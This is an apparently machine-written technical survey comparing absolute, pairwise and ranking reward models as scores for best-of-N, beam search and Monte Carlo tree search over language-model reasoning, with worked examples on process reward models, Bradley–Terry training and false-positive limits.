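# Absolute, pairwise and ranking reward models as guides for search over reasoning paths

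## What a search over reasoning needs from a score

A large language model solves a mathematics problem by writing out steps of reasoning and then an answer. It samples its words from a probability distribution, so a second attempt at the same problem can follow different steps and reach a different answer. Researchers use this variation by letting one fixed model try a problem many times, or branch off partway through an attempt, and keeping whatever looks most promising. This is called test-time scaling because the extra computation goes into answering a question rather than training a bigger model.

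A search over reasoning paths has to separate promising paths from hopeless ones before the answer is known. It usually does this with a reward model, a second learned model whose output serves as a proxy for the quality of the reasoning. Some reward models score each candidate independently of the others, and these scores are called absolute, or pointwise. Others pick the better of two candidates or rank several. How much this difference matters depends on how the search uses the output and on what the output measures.

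### The chance of ending up right

The policy is the language model that writes the reasoning. A solution, or trajectory, is a complete line of reasoning with its final answer. A prefix is the problem and the reasoning steps written so far. A rollout is one continuation of a prefix to a final answer, sampled from a policy.

The utility of a prefix, meaning the thing a search should maximise, is its chance of leading to a correct result. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define it as the probability that a given language model, continuing from the prefix, eventually yields a correct answer. Written as a sum over every way the reasoning could go on, with $\pi$ for the policy and $\phi$ equal to 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

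$$V(x_{1:t}) = \sum_{x_{t+1:T}} \pi(x_{t+1:T} \mid x_{1:t})\,\phi(x_{1:T}).$$

For a finished solution there is nothing left to sum over, so $V$ is 0 or 1. Many papers instead use a Q-value, the chance of success after taking a particular next step. A prefix plus one step is a longer prefix, so for reasoning the two notions are nearly the same.

Nobody can compute this sum, because ten plausible next steps at each of ten remaining stages give ten billion continuations. We can instead estimate it by sampling $n$ rollouts, grading them, and taking the fraction that are correct. But the standard error of that fraction is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/n}$, which shrinks slowly as $n$ grows. Separating a prefix with a 0.60 chance of success from one with a 0.55 chance by two standard errors takes about 780 rollouts from each, and a search may evaluate hundreds of prefixes on a single problem.

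A prefix's value also depends on which model continues it. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Frontier* that a prefix can score high because the stronger model that supplied the training rollouts could finish it, even though the deployed model probably cannot. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports a likely case of this mismatch. A reward model trained on human labels of GPT-4's solutions proved easy to exploit when it scored PaLM 2's solutions. The researchers switched to labels from PaLM 2's own rollouts, so the resulting scores estimate PaLM 2's own chance of success.

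Computing $\phi$ also requires the correct answer, which is unknown at test time. Rollouts can label training problems with known answers, but a search on a new problem has to use a learned score instead. An outcome reward model scores only complete solutions, while a process reward model scores each step or prefix.

### Three ways to search

Best-of-N is the simplest search method. The policy writes $N$ complete solutions independently, the reward model scores each, and the search returns the one with the highest score. If the reward model scores steps, the search must first reduce each solution's step scores to one number, such as the last score, the lowest score, or the product.

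Only the order of the $N$ scores matters here, and only within one problem. As Park and colleagues note, any monotonic transformation of the true success probability would pick the same winner. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) starts from the premise that choosing responses only requires learning the reward up to such a transformation. But the sizes of the scores also matter in weighted best-of-N, a popular variant that adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose two solutions ending in 12 score 0.4 each and one ending in 15 scores 0.7. The answer 12 wins, 0.8 to 0.7. Squaring every score keeps the order the same, but 15 then wins, 0.49 to 0.32.

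Beam search uses scores earlier, while solutions are still incomplete. It starts each round with a fixed number of prefixes, has the policy write several possible next steps for each, scores the extended prefixes, keeps the best few and repeats until the solutions are complete. In the experiments of *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the search keeps four prefixes per round and generates 4, 8 or 12 next steps for each, so the reward model ranks 16, 32 or 48 candidates to select the next four.

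This still uses only the order of the scores, but that order must hold across candidates with different parents. The score has to compare, for example, the fifth step of an induction with the fifth step of an algebraic argument. A reward model could rank the possible next steps of every prefix perfectly and still fail if its scores ran generally higher under one parent than another. Tran and colleagues also stress that ordinary beam search cannot recover a prefix after dropping it, however many correct continuations that prefix had.

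With everything else fixed, the choice of score can determine whether a wider search raises or lowers accuracy. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) ran beam search with three policies and first scored candidates by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is under the policy. Widening the beam from one to four left Qwen's accuracy flat and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With a process reward model in place of perplexity, the same widening raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. The paper attributes the losses to overestimation. As more candidates compete on a noisy score, it becomes more likely that the winner ranks first because of an error in its favor.

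Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) does not throw branches away. It grows a tree of prefixes and divides its effort between branches that have done well and branches it has hardly tried. Each iteration has four phases:

1. Selection. Starting from the problem, move down the tree, choosing one branch at each node, until reaching a node with room for new branches.
2. Expansion. The policy writes one or more next steps, which become new nodes.
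3. Simulation. Estimate the value of a new node, by a rollout or, in many language-model systems, by a reward model.
4. Backpropagation. Pass that value back up the path and update the running average of every branch along it.

For selection the classic rule is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees, which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006. In the form that Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, give for language models, the search at node $s$ takes the branch

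$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}} \right],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the branch's average value so far, $N(s)$ counts visits to the node, $N(s,a)$ counts visits to the branch, and $c$ is a constant that somebody has to choose. The second term is a bonus for neglect. It grows slowly while the search is busy elsewhere and drops with each visit. A later survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), gives 16 to 128 rollouts and a depth of 8 to 20 as typical for mathematics and logic, so the visits are few and their allocation counts.

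### Gaps and levels

UCT adds an exploration bonus to each branch's value, so the size of the gaps between values matters. The search will revisit a branch that trails by 0.05 quite soon, but may never revisit one that trails by 2. Doubling every value has the same effect as halving the exploration constant $c$, while adding the same number to every value on a problem changes nothing, because every branch gains equally. Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn (2025), in *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies*, tested several ways of adapting $c$ to the scale of the rewards in games and recommend setting it to twice the standard deviation of the Q-values in the tree.

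Stretching the scale unevenly does more damage than a bad choice of $c$, because MCTS averages scores. Suppose one branch has two continuations that each have a 0.80 chance of success, and another has continuations with chances of 0.99 and 0.55. The first branch has the higher average, 0.80 to 0.77. Converting the probabilities to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, preserves the order of any two individual values, but the averages become 1.39 and 2.40, which puts the second branch ahead.

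Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, object to numerical rewards in MCTS because people often pick the numbers arbitrarily and the search can behave differently under a different encoding. They replace the average reward with an action's Borda score, the chance that a random result from that action beats a random result from another. This solves the encoding problem, but they acknowledge that the basic version of the method would choose a medical treatment that cures 51 per cent of patients and kills 49 per cent.

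Some searches depend on more than the differences between scores. Sequential Monte Carlo, which also grows prefixes in parallel, chooses the surviving candidates by weighted random sampling. A standard weight is the ratio of a prefix's score to its parent's, so even adding the same constant to every score changes the candidates' chances of survival.

Deciding when to stop also requires an absolute level. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each new solution as a box that holds a random reward $v$ and carries a penalty $c$ for opening it. If the reward distribution is known, the best rule is to stop at the first reward above a threshold $\tau$, where the expected gain from opening one more box, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, v-\tau)]$, equals $c$. A single threshold for all prompts fails in practice because reward scales differ too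 much. Even under one reward model, median rewards varied widely across 100 prompts. Kalayci et al. therefore set a separate benchmark for each prompt, at the 99th percentile of its rewards, and judge new solutions by their distance from it. On two collections of assistant-style prompts, this adaptive rule matched best-of-N with 15 to 35 per cent fewer generations.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) converts each reward to a quantile, the solution's position among everything the policy would write for that prompt. This simplifies the arithmetic. The optimal rule for drawing solutions one at a time needs $(N+1)/2$ draws on average to match the expected quantile of best-of-N, or 8.5 draws when $N$ is 16. However, a quantile does not measure correctness, since even the top 1% of the policy's attempts are wrong on a problem it cannot solve.

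That becomes a real handicap once a system has to divide effort between problems. Park and colleagues derive how many rollouts a prefix needs. If each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up, gives at least one correct solution with probability $C$. For $C = 0.95$ a prefix with $p = 0.60$ needs 4 rollouts and one with $p = 0.10$ needs 29. Now suppose the reward model reports 0.30 for that weaker prefix. The formula allots 9 rollouts, and the chance that any of them is right is 61 per cent, far short of 95. The example is invented but the direction of the error is typical. Park and colleagues found that good process reward models often overestimate success, most of all for weak policies and unfamiliar, hard problems, and Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, start from the same complaint. Both groups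 retrain the output to give cautious lower estimates as well as a best guess.

### Labels, loss and output

People call a reward model "pairwise" when its training labels compare two candidates, when its loss function does, or when it needs two candidates as input each time the search uses it. A model often has one of these properties without the others, and much confusion about formats comes from switching between the three meanings.

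In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain that right-or-wrong labels usually go with cross-entropy (the standard loss for classifiers), numerical ratings with squared error, and preferences between candidates with the Bradley–Terry loss. A model's labels and loss don't determine whether it scores candidates individually or compares them. Skywork-Reward, a general-purpose reward model, learned from 26 million preference pairs, and AceMath's reward model for mathematics learned from ranked lists. Both assign one number to one candidate, so a search can use them exactly as it would use a step classifier. PairJudge RM is trained by ordinary next-word prediction on written judgements, without a Bradley–Terry loss, yet at search time it reads two solutions and picks one. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy itself on pairs,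 which also produces an absolute score for single candidates.

The search uses the reward model's output, and the form of that output determines how many model calls are needed. Scoring ten candidates one at a time takes ten calls, while comparing every pair takes 45. Joppen and Fürnkranz criticize earlier preference-based versions of MCTS for this extra computation. But the labels and the loss determine what the output means, which is not obvious when the model learned from pairs.

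### What a Bradley–Terry score measures

The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952 and serves, among other things, to rank players from the results of matches. It gives each item a score $s$ and sets the probability that A beats B to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training a reward model this way adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}})$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that real data often violate the model's assumptions, which include that preferences never form a cycle and that a single number per item accounts for them.

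The Plackett–Luce model extends the idea to rankings. It builds a ranking by repeated choice: first the best of all the items, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For $n$ items in the order $1, 2, \dots, n$,

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n} e^{s_j}}.$$

With two items this is Bradley–Terry again.

Adding a constant $k$ to every score on one problem does not change the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce loss. In Bradley–Terry, the difference $(s_A + k) - (s_B + k)$ equals $s_A - s_B$. In Plackett–Luce, a factor of $e^k$ appears in the numerator and denominator of each fraction and cancels. The training data therefore cannot determine $k$. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, only differences in scores matter, so a score of 2.3 may correspond to quite different chances of success on two problems.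 Such a shift does not affect best-of-N, beam search or UCT, but it does affect a fixed stopping threshold and the formula for dividing rollouts between problems.

Strictly, each group of candidates linked by comparisons has its own free constant. If every training pair compares two next steps from the same prefix, the constant can differ between prefixes within one problem, which makes the scores unreliable for beam search too. Because a neural network shares its weights across all prefixes, it may well learn sensible offsets anyway, but the loss does not ensure this.

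What do the differences measure? That depends on where the pairs come from, and in one case the answer is exact. Take two prefixes of the same problem with success chances $p_A$ and $p_B$. Run one independent rollout from each. If one succeeds and the other fails, record a win for the successful one; if both succeed or both fail, throw the pair away. Among the pairs that remain,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)}.$$

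Divide top and bottom by $(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$ and write $o = p/(1-p)$ for the odds:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{o_A}{o_A + o_B} = \sigma(\ln o_A - \ln o_B).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log-odds in place of scores. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted score is the log-odds of success plus an unknown constant for each problem. The derivation uses no approximations or assumptions about human preference.

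Two prefixes almost always tie if both are nearly certain to fail or both are nearly certain to succeed. Discarding these ties loses the information about the absolute level of success. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) discusses two extensions of Bradley–Terry that reserve some probability for a tie, with the most reserved when the two scores are close. Both extensions depend only on the gap between the scores, so they cannot distinguish a pair of failures from a pair of successes. Another common method, mentioned in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), counts a tie as half a win for each side. For rollouts, the preference rate is then $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(p_A - p_B)$. This rate is linear in the success probabilities, and Bradley–Terry scores can fit it only roughly.

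Many pipelines instead estimate each prefix's chance of success from a batch of rollouts and mark the higher estimate as the winner. With one rollout each and ties dropped, a 0.60 prefix beats a 0.55 prefix 55 per cent of the time, so the labels reflect the narrow gap. With 800 rollouts each, it wins about 98 per cent of the time. With exact estimates, it always wins, just as it would against a 0.10 prefix. More accurate labelling thus removes information about the size of the gap and leaves only the order. It also causes a problem when fitting the scores. If the better prefix always wins, a larger score difference always lowers the loss, so no finite difference is best. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, study the data patterns that push fitted probabilities to 0 or 1 in this way. A trained network still gives finite differences,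 but their size reflects when training stopped and how smooth the network is.

### One tree on three scales

Suppose A, B and C are three reasoning prefixes for the same problem, with success probabilities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10. Well-calibrated absolute scores would equal those probabilities. Bradley–Terry training on single rollouts would give their log-odds, up to an additive constant that we set to zero here. A method that keeps only the ranking might assign scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.

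Best-of-N selection picks A on all three scales because A ranks first on each, and a beam with room for two keeps A and B. UCT's choices can depend on the scale because it adds a neglect bonus to each branch's value, and the bonus doesn't change with the scale. Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has made 30 visits, 20 to A, 8 to B and 2 to C, with each branch's average equal to its value on the given scale. The neglect bonuses are then 0.41, 0.65 and 1.30 on every scale. The table shows the sums of these bonuses and the values. Its last column shows roughly how UCT divides its first 100 visits among the branches when run from the start.

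| Scale | Values of A, B, C | UCT totals after 30 visits | Next visit | First 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60, 0.55, 0.10 | 1.01, 1.20, 1.40 | C | 53, 39, 8 |
| Log-odds | 0.41, 0.20, −2.20 | 0.82, 0.85, −0.89 | B | 76, 23, 1 |
| Rank quantile | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.41, 1.15, 1.30 | A | 87, 9, 4 |

With the same tree and the same ranking, the search goes to a different branch under each scale. When the scores are probabilities, the search divides most of its 100 visits between prefixes A and B, which are nearly equally good. When the scores are rank quantiles, B gets only about a tenth as many visits as A, although it is just five points behind.

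A better choice of $c$ fixes part of this. Under the rule of Schmöcker and colleagues, a gap's effect depends on its size relative to the standard deviation of the values. For these three prefixes, the gap between A and B is 0.22 standard deviations in probabilities and 0.17 in log-odds, so those two scales would guide the search in much the same way. In rank quantiles the gap is 1.22, the same as the gap between B and C. No choice of $c$ can fix that, because the ranking contains no information about how close A and B were.

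## Scoring each step as right or wrong

An absolute score can hold the information that a ranking discards, if the score is close to the real probability of success. Such scores usually come from a reward model trained as a classifier. A person or a program marks training examples right or wrong, and the model learns to predict the mark.

### From graded answers to graded steps

Early reward models for mathematics learned only from final answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school word problems. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to solve the problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For each test problem, the verifier scored 100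 new solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score. This raised accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.

The verifier was trained to predict, after every token (a word or piece of a word), whether the whole solution would come out right. Each prefix therefore got its label from a single rollout, the one the policy had written. This verifier learned more slowly than one that judged only finished solutions, but ended up better.

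An outcome label does not show where a solution went wrong. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that this mattered little in mathematics, where models trained on outcomes came to approximate feedback on steps, though the paper predicted a looser match in other domains. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and far more step labels. Their human labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and training used the labels only up to the first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K. A process reward model built on GPT-4 chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of them. It beat majority voting and an outcome reward model,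 and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

That outcome model had been trained on different solutions, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large process model to label data for smaller models, which were trained on identical solutions with different kinds of label. The models trained on step labels did better at every data size. The team also tested the large models on science and mathematics exams published after their pre-training data was collected. With 100 solutions to choose from per question, the process model was right on 72.9 per cent of questions, the outcome model on 63.8 per cent and majority voting on 61.3 per cent.

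Because human step labels are expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with rollouts. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight continuations from each step of a solution. A "hard" label is 1 if any of the eight reaches the known answer, and a "soft" label is the fraction that do. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained a process reward model on the hard labels. When used to choose among 256 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-67B, the process model reached 47.0 per cent on MATH, against 45.3 for an outcome model and 45.4 for majority voting. Adding up the process model's scores for solutions with the same final answer, then choosing the answer with the highest total, gave 48.1. On GSM8K, the process model reached 93.3 per cent, against 92.6 for the outcome model.

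Later work has surpassed all these models. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) produced 1.5 million step labels with a method that, according to Liu and colleagues, finds the first error in a solution by binary search. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team kept a training solution only if rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. Their Qwen-PRM-7B scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, a test of locating first errors. The same base model scored 56.5 after training on PRM800K and 28.9 after training on the Math-Shepherd data.

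Many newer step judges write out a check before giving a verdict, and Liu and colleagues list some, such as StepWiser, that learn to do so by reinforcement learning. The rollout method is now used mostly as a baseline. For example, *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) still trains its comparison model on eight rollouts per prefix. *SCAN* (2025) aims to fix the method's two known problems, heavy compute use and noisy labels.

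### What the loss aims at

For a solution with $T$ labelled steps, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[\,y_i \ln r_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-r_i)\,\right],$$

where $y_i$ is the label of step $i$, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and $r_i$ is the reward model's score, between 0 and 1. The loss punishes confident mistakes heavily. A score of 0.99 for a wrong step costs 4.6, while a score of 0.5 costs 0.7.

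Suppose the reward model cannot tell a group of steps apart, so it gives them all the same score $r$, and a fraction $m$ of them have the label 1. Its average loss on the group is $-m\ln r-(1-m)\ln(1-r)$, which is smallest at $r=m$. The ideal score is therefore the probability that the label is 1, and its meaning depends on what the label measures. Unlike Bradley–Terry training, this loss leaves no free constant in the scores, so scores on different problems share one scale.

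With soft labels, the ideal score is the chance of success $V$. With hard labels from eight rollouts, it is the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds, $1-(1-V)^8$. The three prefixes from the previous section have success chances of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10, and a model trained perfectly on hard labels would score them 0.999, 0.998 and 0.57. The order is unchanged, so best-of-N and beam search would make the same choices as with soft labels if the scores were exact. In practice, a small error can swap the first two, and the third score is far too high to use as a chance of success in a stopping rule or a formula for dividing rollouts.

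Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that the lenient rule worked best. As they raised the number of successful rollouts a step needed for a positive label, both best-of-8 accuracy and error location got worse. This makes more sense if the label is meant to measure whether the step is correct rather than its chance of leading to success, since a correct step on a hard problem will often be followed by failures.

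### Correct steps and promising prefixes

Whether a step is correct depends on the reasoning so far, while a prefix's chance of success also depends on what a particular policy will do next. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a prefix as correct if it contains no logical error, so a prefix with an error stays incorrect however it is continued. The chance of success can rise or fall at any step. A sound but difficult proof strategy may have a 5 per cent chance of success because the policy rarely manages to carry it out. A prefix with an arithmetic slip may still have a 70 per cent chance if the policy usually notices the slip later.

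Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* that 15.3 per cent of the solutions in ProcessBench contain at least one wrong step but still reach the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on step labels from three sources. They tested each version on best-of-8, measured by average accuracy on seven benchmarks, and on error location, measured by average ProcessBench score.

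| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 | Error location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The three models rank in the opposite order on the two tests. The best-of-8 differences are small, and plain majority voting beat all three models with 66.2, so that column alone is not enough to choose a labelling method. Still, the reversal is what one would expect from the two meanings. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, and rollout labels estimate the chance of getting it right. ProcessBench checks the reasoning, which is what the human labellers read.

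The chance of success is therefore the more direct target for a search meant to find correct answers. However, eight rollouts estimate it poorly, with a standard error of up to 0.18, and only for the policy that generated them. A step's correctness does not depend on which policy continues the solution, so correctness labels should transfer better to a new policy.

A score meant to measure whether a step is correct can end up measuring whether the final answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues examined several public process reward models and found that four gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40 per cent of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these models were behaving much like outcome reward models.

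### Turning step scores into one number

In best-of-N, the choice between the product of the step scores, the lowest score and the last one can decide which solution wins. Here are three invented solutions to one problem:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 for each of six steps | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
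| Z | 0.98, 0.60, 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The product selects Y, the minimum selects X, and the last step selects Z. X loses under the product only because it is long. With just two steps at 0.90, it would have scored 0.81 and been selected.

The right way to combine the step scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps were, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues define their solution score this way. If each score is instead the chance of success from that point on, the last one already covers the whole solution, and multiplying them counts the same risk of failure several times. Suppose a correct solution to a hard problem scores 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and another that goes wrong at the end scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. Their products are 0.315 and 0.325,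 so a search that multiplies the scores returns the incorrect solution.

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. The last score worked clearly better than the product or the minimum for models trained on rollout labels, and the reverse was true for models trained on human or judge labels. The choice of method does not always make much difference, though. In the PRM800K experiments, the product gave 78.2 per cent and the minimum 77.6. Lee and colleagues, whose step labels outside mathematics came from a judge, found only marginal differences between methods, with the minimum slightly ahead.

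### Wrong steps that pass

The step scores can also be wrong. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that the models err mostly by giving plausible wrong steps too much credit. They think the cause is cross-entropy training on imbalanced labels. In PRM800K, for example, 73.1 per cent of the steps are correct but only 14.2 per cent of the solutions are. On PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors, Qwen-PRM-7B correctly labelled 95.36 per cent of the correct steps but only 30.66 per cent of the wrong ones.

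This explanation of the finding has gaps. Qwen-PRM-7B was trained on filtered rollout labels, not on PRM800K, so the imbalance in PRM800K cannot be the direct cause of its errors. The 14.2 per cent also reflects how the PRM800K solutions were selected, rather than a natural property of step-by-step data. In the project's small first phase, 85.1 per cent of the solutions ended correctly. In the much larger second phase, the share fell to 13.2 per cent because Lightman and colleagues deliberately picked wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, expecting to learn more from them.

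Imbalance also doesn't necessarily distort a cross-entropy score. If 73 per cent of the steps in an ambiguous group are right, 0.73 is the correct score for each of them. But a system that treats every score above 0.5 as right will accept the whole group, including the 27 per cent of steps that are wrong.

The severity of the problem also depends on the model and the test. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its judgements, errs the other way on PRMBench, where it catches 73.92 per cent of wrong steps but recognises only 52.25 per cent of correct ones. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen-PRM-7B located the first error in 55 to 72 per cent of the flawed solutions in ProcessBench, depending on the source of the problems.

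### How false positives cap best-of-N

Agrawal and colleagues derive what such errors do to best-of-N when the score is binary, so that a solution either passes or fails. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's solutions that are correct, $\alpha$ the share of wrong solutions that pass (the false-positive rate), and $\beta$ the share of correct solutions that fail. A random solution passes with probability

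$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

If the $N$ samples are independent, at least one passes with probability $1-(1-q)^N$, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The search then has to pick among the solutions that passed, and since they all have the same score it can only pick at random. Its chance of picking a correct one is the share of correct solutions among those that pass:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} P(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

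If no correct solution fails, $\beta=0$ and this becomes

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

With $p=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.5$, accuracy can't exceed $0.3/0.65$, or about 46 per cent, however many samples the search draws. A single sample is right 30 per cent of the time, and five samples already raise accuracy to 45.9 per cent.

If $\alpha=0$, however, the limit is 1 for any $\beta$ below 1. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct solutions only slows a search, while accepting wrong ones limits how well it can do. But rejecting correct solutions also lowers the limit unless $\alpha=0$. In the example, a $\beta$ of 0.2 lowers it from 0.46 to 0.41, because correct solutions make up a smaller share of those that pass.

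We also can't insert the PRMBench rates directly, because they are measured per step, while $\alpha$ is measured per solution. We can convert them crudely by assuming that all solutions have the same length, each wrong one contains exactly one wrong step, errors on different steps are independent, and a solution passes only if all its steps do. Most of the factors then cancel, so $\alpha/(1-\beta)$ equals the pass rate of wrong steps divided by that of correct steps. For Qwen-PRM-7B this ratio is about 0.73, which gives a ceiling of 0.37 when $p=0.3$, not much better than a single sample.

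The cap depends on the ties that a binary score creates. Most reward models give graded scores, and with these the limit depends on which solutions occupy the top of the score range. Let $G_1(s)$ and $G_0(s)$ be the shares of correct and wrong solutions that score above $s$. As $N$ grows, the winner's score climbs towards the top, and if the ratio $G_0(s)/G_1(s)$ settles to a value $\lambda$ there, the winner is correct with probability

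$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\lambda}.$$

So $\lambda$ takes the place of $\alpha$, and we can learn little about $\lambda$ from a cut-off in the middle of the range. Half of all wrong solutions might score above 0.5 while none scores above 0.95. If some correct solutions score above 0.95, $\lambda$ is 0 and a large enough search always succeeds. But wrong solutions might also cluster at the very top of the range. Then $\lambda$ exceeds 1, and a very large search does worse than a single sample.

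Cobbe and colleagues found early evidence of this. Accuracy with their 6-billion-parameter verifier rose until there were about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. A binary score that beats chance on every problem cannot cause such a fall, because extra samples only make it more likely that at least one passes. Wrong solutions must therefore have been over-represented among the highest-scoring ones, at least on some problems. Lightman and colleagues saw a similar but slight decline on the easiest fifth of problems with their outcome model, but not with their process model. Accuracy can also fall in beam search as the beam gets wider.

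### Retraining on pairs that share a prefix

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, retrains Qwen-PRM-7B with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of next steps, one correct and one incorrect, that follow the same prefix. Suppose the correct step scores 0.85 and the incorrect one 0.80. Cross-entropy treats the 0.80 as a large error and pushes it towards 0, although the incorrect step may share most of its reasoning with the correct one. The pairwise loss only pushes the two scores further apart. At search time the retrained model still scores one candidate at a time, so it remains an absolute reward model even though it was trained with a pairwise loss. Other methods apply ranking losses to ordinary step labels by comparing the steps within one solution.

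The step labels in PRM800K yield about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues take a later step from the same solution and treat it as a wrong next step at the current point. For example, in a solution to a quadratic equation, the final root is correct and relevant, but it should not appear before the simplification that leads to it. These additions bring the total to about 220,000 pairs, but they may also teach the model to reject legitimate shortcuts.

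Training then moves from easy pairs to hard ones, with difficulty measured by the gap between the current scores. The method drops every pair in which the wrong step outscores the correct one, although these are the clearest cases of the fault PRISM is meant to fix. The stated reason is that the model cannot learn reliably from them.

In the headline result, the complete training recipe reduces false positives on PRMBench from 69.34 per cent for the untouched model to 47.13 per cent. This reduction combines the effects of a new loss, new data and a new training order. To isolate the effect of the loss, Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on identical data with each loss. Cross-entropy gave 67.26 per cent false positives and the pairwise loss gave 61.75 per cent, a difference of 5.5 points, or about a quarter of the headline reduction.

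The other runs help to explain where the rest came from:

| Training of Qwen-PRM-7B | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Correct steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.34 | 4.27 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.13 | 7.10 |
| The same, easy pairs first | 60.58 | 7.20 |
| Cross-entropy with the added data, 132,000 pairs | 67.00 | 6.00 |
| Full PRISM recipe, 132,000 pairs | 47.13 | 12.69 |

Adding data under cross-entropy made almost no difference, and neither did ordering the pairs on the small set. Most of the improvement seems to need both the pairwise loss and the added data. The table has no run that combines these two without the ordering, so the ordering may matter more on the larger set.

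The last column shows that PRISM rejects three times as many correct steps as the original model. Some of the fall in false positives could therefore come from generally lower scores rather than better discrimination. This is especially a concern with a pairwise loss, which rewards only the gap between two scores and lets their overall level drift, while the false-positive rate depends on a fixed cut-off. Agrawal and colleagues compared PRISM with the original model across a range of cut-offs and found a better trade-off between the two errors, so part of the gain does come from better discrimination. They report only the false positives for the comparison of losses on identical data.

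Results on ProcessBench are less favourable. After three of the four training stages, the model located more errors but recognised fewer correct solutions. Its combined score barely changed on GSM8K (81.8 to 82.4) and MATH (77.2 to 77.0), and fell on OlympiadBench (66.7 to 64.8). In the crude conversion used earlier, the full recipe raises the ceiling for $p=0.3$ from 0.37 to 0.44. It also cuts a correct ten-step solution's chance of passing from 62 to 26 per cent, so the search needs more samples to get near that ceiling.

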